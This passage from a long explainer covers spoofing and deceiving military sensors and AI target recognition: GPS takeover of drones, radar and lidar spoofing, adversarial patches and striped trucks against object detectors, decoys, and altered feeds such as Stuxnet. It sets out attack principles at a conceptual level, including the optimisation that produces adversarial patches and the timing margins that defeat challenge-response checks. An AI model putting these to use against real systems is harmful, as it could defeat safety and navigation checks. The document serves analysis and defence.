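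In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) distinguish overt capture of a drone from covert capture, in which the attacker also avoids alarms from navigation software that compares GPS with other sensors. They tested receivers to see whether covert capture of a moving target was possible, and simulated the control that might follow. In a field test, they captured a drone and achieved rudimentary control, but it crashed after unrecoverable navigation errors. The test is strong evidence that spoofing can bring down a civilian drone, but not that an attacker can divert one over a long distance without being noticed.

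Later work has come closer to full control. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (2022) describes tests on popular DJI and Autel drones in which an operator could change the false trajectory in real time. The paper also lists the difficulties of taking over a drone completely without crashing it. The tests took place in a closed chamber, where the attacker does not have to follow a distant, moving aircraft.

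Giving a target the wrong coordinates, as in the truck and farmhouse example, requires less control than landing a drone, because the attacker only has to shift the reported position, not steer the aircraft.

### The drone that Iran captured in 2011

The United States lost control of an RQ-170, a CIA surveillance drone, in early December 2011. Iran then displayed one that looked largely intact, and President Obama asked for its return. These facts are well established. People often cite the loss as proof that spoofing can steal a military drone.

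How the drone came down in Iran is disputed. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that Iran jammed the drone's communications, which switched it to autopilot, and then fed it false GPS coordinates so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. American aeronautical engineers said it navigated mainly by inertial sensors.

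Some experts have suggested that Iran could have jammed the military GPS signals and spoofed the civil ones. This would have worked only if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil GPS, which no public evidence confirms. A malfunction is also possible, though that explanation would have to account for how the aircraft came down in good condition.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* says the case underscored the fear of spoofing but did not prove that spoofing occurred. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) presents the Iranian account as fact, citing a web page that lists the top ten spoofing events. Repeating the account adds no evidence for it. In 2016, Psiaki and Humphreys knew of no confirmed malicious attack that used the gradual method.

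### Interference in 2025 and 2026

GPS interference is now routine in several regions. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* cites a report by governments around the Baltic that Russian jamming affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. In April, it affected 27.4 percent of flights in the region. Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku. Konsekwencje dla żeglugi* reports that researchers from Gdynia Maritime University recorded repeated jamming at sea from the direction of Kaliningrad, sometimes lasting up to 20 hours.

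A Lithuanian regulator said in May 2026 that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad from three in early 2025 to 36, with a reach of 450 kilometres. Europa Liberă Moldova's *Rusia poate falsifica semnalul GPS „în profunzime” în Europa, avertizează Lituania* notes that the regulator did not explain how he measured the reach, and that Moscow has often denied such accusations.

The distance is plausible for airliners but not for low-flying drones. These radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them from reaching distant aircraft that fly low. Signals from a 30-metre mast can reach an aircraft 450 kilometres away at an altitude of about 11 kilometres, but they can reach a drone at 100 metres only within about 65 kilometres. An Estonian air traffic controller gives the same reason for the lack of disruption at Tallinn Airport in ERR News'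 *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions*. Flight statistics are therefore a poor guide to the disruption of drones at the front, where the nearest jammer may be only a few kilometres away.

*Chasing Lightning* (2026) identifies 75 days since 2019 on which interference from space weakened GNSS reception across Europe, by as much as a factor of ten. It traces the interference to a Russian constellation of early-warning satellites and identifies one of the satellites with high confidence. Tracing the source does not show whether the interference was intentional.

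Attribution is often less certain. When jamming hit northern Europe in two waves in November 2026, a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the disruption over Stockholm, while an analyst suspected a ship with its tracker off. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, also reports that a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio had to climb again, but changed runway and landed on time.

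The Iran war brought interference on a much larger scale. The shipping intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 commercial ships with disrupted navigation on 28 February, the first day of the war (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). Some appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, recorded 1,735 interference events affecting 655 vessels by 3 March, most of them lasting three to four hours. By 7 March, Windward's daily count had passed 1,650 ships, according to The Indian Express' *Why GPS jamming around the Strait of Hormuz*.

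Newsbeast's *Σκιώδης πόλεμος GPS στον Κόλπο* later cited a Windward total of more than a million incidents in the Gulf since the war began. That total and the 1,735 events were evidently counted differently, so comparing them would be misleading. UNN's *Трафік через Ормузьку протоку неухильно зростає, а GPS-перешкод стає менше* (2026) reports that interference in the strait had fallen by late June as traffic recovered. But in November it was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

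Iran is probably not the only source of the interference. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* think the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may also be interfering with signals, and a RUSI specialist quoted by Newsbeast includes the United States. All of them have reason to protect sites from weapons that use satellite navigation. A drone may therefore get a false position from its own side's defences.

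Less public data is available on spoofing in the war in Ukraine. Lloyd's List Intelligence reported in 2026 that signs of spoofing were among the most intense in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov, and that spoofing had become harder to detect over the past year. These signs come from the positions that ships broadcast, so this kind of count leaves out military drones over the front, which don't broadcast theirs.

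Much of the spoofing in these wars is easy to notice. According to Hunt, ships on tracking maps appear to sail in perfect circles or jump to an airport. A defender who wants to keep drones away from a refinery doesn't need to hide the spoofing. But the counts include only interference that somebody noticed, so they would leave out a successful gradual takeover.

### What each defence catches and misses

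The cheapest defence is to monitor signal strength. A sudden rise in received power suggests a nearby transmitter, which exposes an attacker who overpowers the satellite signals. This check can miss a gradual takeover, in which the false signals are only slightly stronger than the real ones. During such a takeover, however, the two sets of signals distort each other as they separate. Psiaki and Humphreys recommend monitoring both power and distortion, since false signals strong enough to hide the distortion will cause a detectable rise in power. But the distortion is brief, and reflections from buildings or terrain produce a similar effect.

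The direction a satellite signal comes from is harder to fake. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. A receiver with two or more antennas can detect this by comparing how the signals arrive at each antenna, as one system did in real time aboard a yacht. An attacker could defeat the check by surrounding the victim with transmitters in believable directions, but that would be expensive and cumbersome, particularly against a moving drone.

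Directional antennas can also reduce reception from the direction of the interference, so they help against jamming as well as spoofing. An array of four elements can typically suppress three sources at once, but an enemy can respond with more transmitters. The arrays add cost and weight, which matters on a small, cheap drone. A simpler antenna that is more sensitive towards the sky than towards the horizon weakens signals from the ground, but does not reduce interference from a satellite overhead.

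Authentication helps receivers detect forged navigation data. Galileo's version, OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), has been in operation since July 2025 and is free to use. The satellite uses a secret key to compute a short code, sends the code with its navigation data, and publishes the key a little later. The receiver stores the data and checks the code once the key arrives. Someone who invents navigation data cannot produce a valid code before the key is published. Military signals go further by encrypting the ranging code, the pattern a receiver uses to measure travel time, so an outsider cannot generate it in advance.

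Neither method stops jamming, because a receiver can authenticate only a signal it receives. The methods also don't stop every rebroadcast, because a recording of genuine signals contains genuine codes. OSNMA authenticates the data but not the time it arrives, so an attacker may be able to read the unpredictable bits as they come in and copy them into false signals after a short delay.

Such delays can reveal the attack. If a rebroadcasting station is three kilometres from the drone, its signals make the drone's clock appear at least ten microseconds slow. A receiver with a stable clock may detect the jump, while one with a cheap clock may not. Authentication is also useless if the receiver switches to unprotected signals when the protected ones disappear. Some experts suspected that the RQ-170 had this weakness.

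Radio jamming does not affect inertial sensors, and they limit how quickly an attacker can move the false position without being noticed. With the constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared used earlier, an inertial system could be wrong by 400 metres after about 4 minutes and 43 seconds. A spoofer who takes at least that long to shift the position by 400 metres can stay within the error the operator expects. With a sensor ten times as accurate, the same shift would take about 15 minutes. Inertial sensors therefore reveal sudden jumps but miss slow drift, even when software fuses their data with GNSS.

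Matching camera images to stored terrain images gives a drone a position that does not depend on satellites, and the error does not build up. If the satellite receiver places the drone over a village while the camera shows a river bend, software can reject the satellite position. The method works poorly over water, snow or uniform fields, and in darkness or fog unless the drone has a suitable sensor. The software can also confuse two similar road junctions and match the wrong place with high confidence. An enemy may try to deceive the camera too.

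Detecting spoofing is easier than recovering the true position afterwards. Psiaki and Humphreys note that researchers have studied recovery much less than detection, and that recovery is impossible from GNSS alone if the attacker has drowned out the real signals. In that case, a drone that detects spoofing may be no better off than a jammed one. It is still safer than a drone that continues with false coordinates, provided it has another way to navigate.

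### Deceiving radar, lasers and motion sensors

A radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return. An enemy transmitter can record the pulse and send back a copy, and each microsecond of added delay makes the false object appear 150 metres farther away. Changing the copy's frequency slightly gives the object a false speed. As with GNSS, the attacker can cover the real echo with a stronger copy and then gradually change the copy's delay, so that the radar follows an object that isn't there. To make an object appear closer than the transmitter, the attacker has to predict the next pulse. Designers make this harder by varying the pulses.

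Laser ranging (lidar) has the same weakness, because a lidar receiver may register another laser's pulse as an echo of its own. Researchers have used this to add false objects to a lidar's three-dimensional picture and to remove real ones. The attacker must get light into a small receiver at the right moment.

Motion sensors transmit nothing, but an attacker can still disturb them with sound. Many small gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the movement of a tiny mass on springs. Sound close to the mass's natural frequency can shake it, and the electronics may register the vibration as rotation or acceleration. The attack is much harder from a distance because sound spreads out. At 100 metres, its intensity is at most about a ten-thousandth of what it was at one metre.

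Much of the research on lidar, and some of the testing of other ranging sensors, comes from work on self-driving cars. The same physics applies to military equipment, but the success rates may differ. A car follows a road at a predictable height, often close to places where an attacker can set up equipment. It is much harder to keep a laser on the sensor of a drone two kilometres away that is changing height and direction. The results are more relevant to ground robots and vehicles on a known track, or to a drone hovering near an enemy position. Military sensors may also have protections that commercial ones lack, but outsiders can rarely test those protections.

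### Challenge and response

A sensor that transmits can test whether its echoes are real. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) develop PyCRA, a method they introduced in 2015. The sensor briefly stops transmitting at a moment an attacker cannot predict. A real object returns no echo during the pause, so any apparent echo must come from another source. The method needs no cooperation from the object, which is important because objects such as trucks cannot authenticate themselves to the sensor.

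The test's security depends on the attacker being slow to react. *Sampling Race*, a reply from researchers at the Korean institute KAIST, points out that the sensor also takes time to react, because its electronics measure the incoming signal at intervals. According to the paper, an attacker who detects the silence and stops transmitting before the sensor registers the false signal will pass the test. Faster sampling gives the attacker less time to do this, but the attacker can also buy faster electronics.

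False signals are also harder to detect at long range. A radar that looks for objects up to three kilometres away continues to receive genuine echoes for 20 microseconds after it stops transmitting, so it cannot assume that signals arriving in that time are false. An attacker 1.5 kilometres away detects the silence after five microseconds, and the last false signal takes another five to reach the radar. The attacker therefore has ten microseconds to stop transmitting without being noticed. Longer silences don't remove this margin, and they deprive the sensor of measurements that a moving vehicle may need to stay under control.

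Challenge and response is therefore most useful against attackers with slow or simple equipment. It also works only for sensors that transmit, such as radar and lidar. Cameras, thermal imagers and GNSS receivers have no transmission to interrupt, so their operators have to look for deception in other ways.

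## Can decoys and camouflage defeat AI recognition?

Decoys and camouflage can defeat AI recognition, but how often they succeed in war is largely unknown. Researchers have designed printed patterns that confuse a particular model, and these work well in computer tests but much less well when viewed from a drone. Ordinary decoys and unusual paint require no knowledge of the model, and armies already use both. All of these methods change the scene rather than the sensor, so authentication and better antennas don't stop them.

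### What a detector learns

An object detector is a perception model that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and labels it. To train one, people collect thousands of images and mark the trucks, buses and tanks in them. The network starts with random internal settings, called weights, so its first answers are guesses. A formula called the loss measures how far these guesses are from the marked answers. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times.

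Training produces a series of filters. The early ones usually respond to edges and changes of colour, and the later ones to combinations, such as a row of wheels below a flat load bed. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the algorithm learns on its own how to link colours, patterns and textures to labels. If most Russian trucks in the training images are forest green and carry a white "Z", the paint and the letter will probably contribute to the label "truck", although a truck without them is just as dangerous.

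Training rewards correct answers only on the images in the training set. If none of those images shows a truck with black and white stripes, training has not determined how the model will label one. The model may still label it correctly because the wheels and outline are unchanged, or the stripes may outweigh those features and lead to a wrong label. Engineers call such an input "out of distribution".

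If the model accepted a wider range of trucks, it would be harder to evade but more dangerous to civilians, because it would be more likely to mistake their vehicles for military ones. De Cubber points out that an army with a model trained on military buses wouldn't want it to include school buses.

### Weather, terrain and new data

Accuracy can also fall without any action by an enemy. Fog reduces contrast, snow covers the edges of a truck's load bed, and low sun adds a shadow that may be longer than the truck. Terrain matters because models also learn from the background. A detector trained mostly on vehicles on roads may miss one in a ploughed field.

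Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured how simulated weather affected a car detector, using images taken from about 40 metres up. On the original images, the detector's mean average precision, a score that depends on false detections as well as the share of cars found, was 56.2 percent. It fell to 34.2 percent with simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of brightness. The detector was an older design, so a current military model may do better with or without the simulated weather.

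Armies publish few figures on how accurately their models recognize targets. In the best-known example, the US Air Force believed that one model was about 90 percent accurate, but its accuracy on new data was about 25 percent. These figures come from an official's remarks in 2021, not from a published test, so they are useful as a warning but unreliable as a measurement. They are also a poor guide to the models of 2026, for which comparable figures are hard to find. Manufacturers prefer to quote recognition ranges and hit rates. A hit rate also depends on how well the drone flies, so it doesn't measure how often the software identifies objects correctly.

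### Optimising a pattern against a model

The method that trains a detector can also be used to attack it. During training, a program keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. During an attack, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts part of the image to increase the loss:

Training: choose *w* to minimise the average of *L*(*f*_w(*x*), *y*)

Attack: choose *p* to maximise the average of *L*(*f*_w(*x* with *p*), *y*)

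Here *x* is an image, *y* is the correct answer, *f*_w is the model with weights *w*, *L* is the loss and *p* is the pattern the attacker adds.

A simplified model shows why this is so effective. Suppose the raw score for "truck" is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. A person would struggle to see a change of 0.02 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the changes are random in direction, most cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.02. If every change is in the direction that lowers the score, the score drops by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. In the earlier example with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, that would reduce confidence in "truck" from 0.94 to 0.67.

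Someone who paints a truck cannot control every pixel in the enemy's image, so researchers usually confine the change to a printed patch and allow strong colours within it. The patch has to work from different angles and in different light, so they use software to test it on many randomly varied scenes and find a pattern that works on average. Such patterns can hide an object from a recognition model or make the model detect one that isn't there. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist, describes a plastic turtle made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017 with a shell pattern that led a computer to classify it as a rifle.

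Success also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, perhaps because the other side used a public model or lost a drone that contained them. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and has to design the pattern against a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one.

### Tests from above

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first trials with real cars, a white-box attack by a team in Australia. The team placed printed patterns on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around them. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres, in sunlight and in shade. The patterns reduced the detector's average confidence that a car was present by amounts ranging from about 25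 percent for a white car in the sun to about 80 percent for a blue car in the shade, although the blue car's score was also lower before the attack.

These percentages measure the drop in the detector's score, not the share of cars it missed. Suppose a detector gives a car a score of 0.91 and reports everything above 0.5. A 25 percent reduction leaves a score of 0.68, so the detector still reports the car, but an 80 percent reduction leaves 0.18, which is too low for the car to be reported.

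By contrast, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found patches "entirely ineffective" in a test at a greater height, reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They filmed a Jeep in the California desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), using patches designed against four versions of a widely used detector. Glare, dust and trees distorted the patterns but also made the Jeep itself harder to detect, so the test is a poor measure of the patches' effect. None of the models was state of the art or suited to the site, and some of the evaluation was qualitative.

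Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, limited their pattern to colours their printer could reproduce. They photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without the printed decal, at distances equivalent to heights of about 21 to 49 metres. The decal did not hide the vehicle in any of the 21 pairs of photographs.

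The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 21 attempts succeeded. If a decal succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no success in 21 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)²¹. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is 13.3 percent, so the researchers conclude only that the rate is probably below that. The physical test therefore cannot rule out the 12.1 percent rate that their simulation gave for views from nearly overhead. The decal did succeed once at closer range, in a photograph outside the range of heights that the simulation covered.

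In that simulation, the decal's success rate against a model that labels every pixel in an image fell sharply with camera height. It succeeded in 69 percent of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres, 18 percent from 30 to 40 metres, 7 percent from 40 to 50 metres and 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three test vehicles. Against four ordinary object detectors, the decal succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than a control decal of the same size.

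Woo and Lee also include results for printed patches on real cars. They credit the results to Du and colleagues, so the two papers count as one field test.

*VFACamou* (2026) describes patterned clothing intended to hide soldiers from human observers as well as AI detectors during drone reconnaissance. It claims significantly lower detection rates across several detectors. If a drone's height matters as much for clothing as it does for decals, the clothing may help only against drones that fly low.

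### Why laboratory results weaken outdoors

Distance removes the detail that these patterns depend on. If each pixel covers ten centimetres of the roof, the camera averages stripes two centimetres wide into grey. Sunlight, dirt and the printer's limited colours change the pattern further. A designer can use larger shapes, but that leaves fewer ways to influence the model.

A pattern also has to work in many situations. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 simulated images, and every one succeeded. A single printable pattern for all vehicles and heights succeeded in only 42 percent of the same images. Published pictures in which a vehicle goes completely undetected may therefore show a pattern made for that one picture. Such a pattern is of little use to a crew that doesn't know where the drone will come from.

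In computer tests, patterns on the ground around a car worked better than patterns on its roof, but outdoors the roof patterns generally did better. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint alter how a ground pattern lines up with the car, while a roof pattern moves with the car.

Patterns are also much less effective against a model unfamiliar to the attacker. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tested digital patches on images of uncrewed attack boats seen from the shore. The patches hid the boats in 18 to 29 percent of attempts when the attacker knew the model or a related one, but in only 5 to 8 percent when the model had a different design. None of the 420 configurations led the model to label a hostile boat as harmless.

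Some of the effect of adversarial patterns in the laboratory does not depend on their design. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random pattern on the roof reduced the detector's score from 56.2 to 20.0 percent, while a comparable optimised pattern reduced it to 6.0 percent. The random pattern thus achieved about 72 percent of the optimised pattern's reduction. This supports Hartnett and colleagues' point that an adversarial patch is only worth the trouble if it works better than cheap alternatives. For a truck crew, those include mud, branches and a tarpaulin.

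A printed pattern may also be too small to have any effect at the range where drones recognise targets, which is about a kilometre in Ukraine. It might work in the last 30 metres, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers those in about a second. By then its operator may already have selected the truck, so the pattern would have to confuse the software that tracks the truck.

Even so, the failed tests do not prove that military models are safe. Civilian researchers attacked a few models with small budgets. A state can capture drones, extract their software and run many more trials, and it has good reason not to publish the results.

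### Russia's striped trucks

By about the end of May 2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks with bold black and white stripes. Ukraine was then using drones such as the American-made Hornet to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. In the First World War, navies painted similar "dazzle" patterns on ships to make their speed and course harder to judge. The trucks' stripes are apparently meant to make them look unlike the vehicles in an AI model's training images.

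Todd Humphreys, who took part in the Texas drone-spoofing experiments, told RFE/RL that the paint may be more effective than many people realise, but he expects any one design to work only for a short time. The drone's owner would need to retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint. One truck has already appeared with swirls instead of stripes. Infobae and the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) argue much the same, but both rely on Humphreys, so they add little independent support.

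The paint may not help much. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* notes that many drones also carry thermal imagers, which paint may hardly affect, and that stripes can make a truck easier for people to spot in open country. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that develops military technology, says that a human always authorises strikes. If so, the stripes have to keep the operator from noticing the truck at all, because an operator who looks at it will recognise it easily. The Hornet reportedly lets an operator choose an object that AI may have flagged, and an operator supervising several drones may never notice a truck that the software fails to flag.

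None of these accounts measures the effect. Brave1 told the original publisher of Infobae's article that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia, a claim it has an obvious interest in making, and it gave RFE/RL no details. Comparing losses among striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks would provide better evidence, though even that could mislead if the army painted its most exposed trucks first.

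Russia has tried other ways to confuse recognition software besides the stripes. In 2023, photographs showed rows of old tyres on the wings of parked Russian aircraft. Some Russian drones now also carry dazzle patterns, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify.

### Decoys that imitate heat, radar and radio

A decoy may need a heater to fool a thermal imager and a transmitter to fool a radio receiver. To fool radar, it can carry a Luneburg lens, a layered device that makes a small object look larger by reflecting radar waves back towards their source.

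The best-documented decoys of this kind in Ukraine are drones. War on the Rocks reports that since 2024 Russia has mixed armed Shahed drones with unarmed foam Gerberas and wooden Parodiyas, both fitted with Luneburg lenses. On radar they look similar enough for air defences to treat them as threats. Media reports say decoys have made up half of some swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Ukraine has responded partly with interceptor drones such as the $2,500 Sting, so shooting down a decoy may cost less than building one.

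Defenders waste ammunition on these decoys, but that doesn't prove the decoys fool AI. A defender who suspects that half the drones are unarmed may still shoot at all of them, because one armed drone that gets through could destroy a power station.

There is less evidence from the field. Some inflatable copies of armoured vehicles include electronics and radio transmitters, which make them more convincing to machines but more expensive. According to War on the Rocks, a decoy meant to use up small attack drones should cost a fraction of the $400 that each drone costs, and there is no known documented use of transmitters that cheap.

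It also describes Operation Vivaldi in September 2026, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps combined false signatures and a feint with jamming and strikes on Russian drone teams. The corps retook the settlement of Nove, and its commander called deception a key factor. Because the corps used these measures together, outsiders cannot tell how much the false signatures contributed.

The Chinese exercise in which decoys exposed an AI-assisted opponent took place at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. According to Defense One, the Blue Force launched a night strike that appeared to destroy the Red Force's artillery. When Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the action and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half its firing units. The Red commander said he had set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of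 troops and units.

The story comes from the winning commander, and it doesn't separate the software's mistakes from those of Blue's officers. People might have fired at the same decoys without AI. But it does illustrate the danger of firing at decoys, because Blue's guns gave away their positions with the first salvo, and better recognition afterward could not undo that.

### Ten launchers among ninety decoys

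When real targets are rare, most of a model's alarms can be false, as in the earlier example of military trucks. An enemy can create this situation deliberately by adding decoys. Suppose a valley contains 100 objects that look like missile launchers, of which 10 are real and 90 are decoys. The model flags 90 percent of the launchers and 30 percent of the decoys:

- Real launchers flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
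- Decoys flagged: 90 × 0.30 = 27
- Total alarms: 9 + 27 = 36
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 36 = 25 percent

A manufacturer could truthfully say that this model finds 90 percent of launchers, or that it is 72 percent accurate, since it labels 72 of the 100 objects correctly (9 launchers and 63 decoys). But an officer about to fire at an alarm needs to know the chance that it is a real launcher, which is 25 percent here. The manufacturer cannot know that figure in advance because it depends on how many decoys the enemy has put in the valley.

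The model is still useful for deciding where to look. One in ten of the objects in the valley is a launcher, compared with one in four of the flagged objects and only one of the 64 that the model didn't flag. Sending a drone to inspect the 36 flagged objects makes much more sense than inspecting all 100 or attacking the 36 without inspection.

Better recognition helps, but the enemy can respond with more decoys. If the enemy has 90 decoys and retraining cuts the share flagged as real targets from 30 to 10 percent, false alarms fall from 27 to 9, and half of all alarms are real. The enemy could bring false alarms back to 27 by using 270 decoys. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the model could flag only one of the original 90 decoys.

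How much the false alarms matter depends partly on the price of the weapon. An army that attacks all 36 flagged objects, and hits every one, uses four weapons for each real launcher. With attack drones at $400 each, excluding the sensor and explosive, that costs $1,600 per launcher. With Javelin missiles at about $217,000 each, the US price in 2021, it costs nearly $870,000. Cheap drones therefore make decoys less effective at exhausting an enemy's budget. If the other 90 objects are civilian trucks instead of decoys, attacking the 27 false alarms may kill civilians, and cheap weapons make it easier to attack every flagged object.

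### Defences and the cost of deception

Varied training data is the most direct defence. An army can photograph its own vehicles in snow, dust and strange paint, and add images of decoys it has found. Defense One reported that in August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment similarly included both real and fake targets in exercises for its pilots. But new images are only useful if somebody knows what they show. An undetected decoy may enter the training set as a real launcher, and an enemy may plant such mistakes deliberately, which is a form of data poisoning.

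In adversarial training, engineers generate patterns that fool the model, label the altered images correctly and train the model on them. They then repeat the process with the retrained model. This makes known kinds of attack harder, but it requires more computing, often reduces accuracy on ordinary images and may not work against a new kind of pattern. Woo and Lee recommend training on patterns in physically realistic positions, as well as checking for unusual patches on vehicles and for detections that change strangely from one video frame to the next.

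Using several wavelengths forces the enemy to deceive more than one sensor. In the valley, suppose a second sensor also flags 90 percent of launchers and 30 percent of decoys, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If an alarm requires both sensors to flag the same object, about eight launchers and eight decoys will trigger one, so half the alarms are real. But the system now misses about two launchers instead of one. The improvement will be smaller if the enemy has prepared for both sensors. Defense One reports that a Chinese company, Huaqin Technology, sells camouflage against radar, infrared and visual detection together.

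An object's behavior can expose a disguise that looks perfect in a photograph. Houthi forces have attacked ships in the Red Sea with boats disguised as fishing craft, some with dummies aboard. Reifschneider simulated attacks on a fixed site near the coast and tested whether each boat moved like the type of boat it appeared to be. When boats that looked like pleasure craft headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast they were approaching it flagged 94 to 95 percent of the attacks, compared with 12 percent for a check on speed alone.

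An attacker can avoid these checks by moving like an ordinary boat, but an approach slow enough to pass takes at least 31 minutes from six nautical miles away. The defender may not get all of that time as warning, because a boat that turns towards the site at the last moment can leave only about a minute. The two checks together also wrongly flagged 4.9 percent of harmless boats, and 12.3 percent of pleasure craft. If 1,000 harmless boats approach for every attacker, the checks would raise about 49 false alarms for each real attack.

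Long surveillance can also expose decoys on land, such as a wooden truck that nobody refuels or drives. A deceiver can add signs of use, but each one takes money or labour. The Chinese company JX Gauss advertises inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Making such a vehicle appear to drive away, leave tracks and return would require much more equipment, or a crew who could otherwise operate a real one.

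Models can also learn to recognise decoys, so War on the Rocks predicts that any advantage will be brief. But an army has to inspect a decoy closely to confirm that it is fake, often after wasting weapons on it. The deceiver can then change the design. A truck crew can afford to repaint often, but replacing a field of $50,000 inflatable tanks every time the enemy retrains its software is much more expensive.

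## What if the equipment, the feed or the data has been hacked?

Decoys and painted stripes leave the sensors working as intended, but an intruder who breaks into a drone, its data link or the database behind it can read the data, cut it off or change it. Changes are the hardest to notice because the screen still shows a believable picture. Intruders have both read data and cut it off in war. The best public evidence of intruders changing data comes from sabotage at an Iranian nuclear plant and from tests on American weapons.

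### Reading, cutting and changing

In December 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had intercepted live video from American Predator drones with commercial software that cost about $26. The drones sent the video unencrypted, so anyone with suitable equipment could watch it. American troops discovered the problem when they found recordings on a captured militant's laptop. There was no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone or altered its video.

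An enemy who only reads the feed can learn which places the drone is watching and move the truck before an attack. The enemy can also see what the truck looks like from above, which helps in building decoys. But the picture the drone's own side receives remains accurate.

An enemy who cuts the feed, for example by jamming the link, may end the mission, but the operator notices the loss, and the attack doesn't add false objects to the map, such as a truck that isn't there.

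An intruder who changes the feed can erase a truck, add one or replay an old recording. Delaying the video may be enough to mislead viewers. If it arrives five minutes late with a false timestamp, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour is more than three kilometres from where the screen shows it.

Such changes can also get past automatic plausibility checks. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) examines software that learns from unattacked data what normal movement looks like. If the truck drives north to a bridge and an intruder substitutes the track of a truck driving east to a farm, the false track passes because it is also normal. The error can be as large as the distance between the two accepted paths that are farthest apart.

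Their remedy is to predict each new reading from earlier ones and reject readings that don't fit the path the object was following. In their experiments, when the attacker didn't know about this check, the estimates were almost as good as if the defender had known which sensors were false. Extra checks limited the damage from attackers who did know. But the predictions depend on earlier readings that the software accepted as genuine, so the method probably protects less well against an intruder who was there from the start.

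### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-documented case of altered readings. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where industrial computers called controllers ran thousands of centrifuges. Stuxnet infected the controllers and recorded their readings during normal operation. It then made the centrifuges run at damaging speeds while replaying the recorded readings, so operators saw normal values and alarm software that relied on those readings was not triggered.

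The operators needed evidence that did not pass through the infected controllers, such as a separate vibration sensor or a count of broken machines. Watching the screens more closely would not have helped. Outside analysts estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, though some of these may have broken down for ordinary reasons. An antivirus company in Belarus found Stuxnet after it had spread to other computers. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

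The technique is not unique to Stuxnet. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of attacks and faults in computer-controlled machines, includes replayed messages that imitate genuine sensor updates. It also warns that brief, precise attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary disturbances using statistics alone.

A battle site is harder to fake with an old recording than a centrifuge hall. Readings from a machine running at constant speed barely change from day to day, so old ones look current. In a video of a field, shadows move and clouds pass. Video recorded at noon yesterday may look right if it is played at noon today, but at three o'clock its shadows would point the wrong way. An officer who sees only a truck symbol on a map can't make this check.

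### What testers did to American weapons

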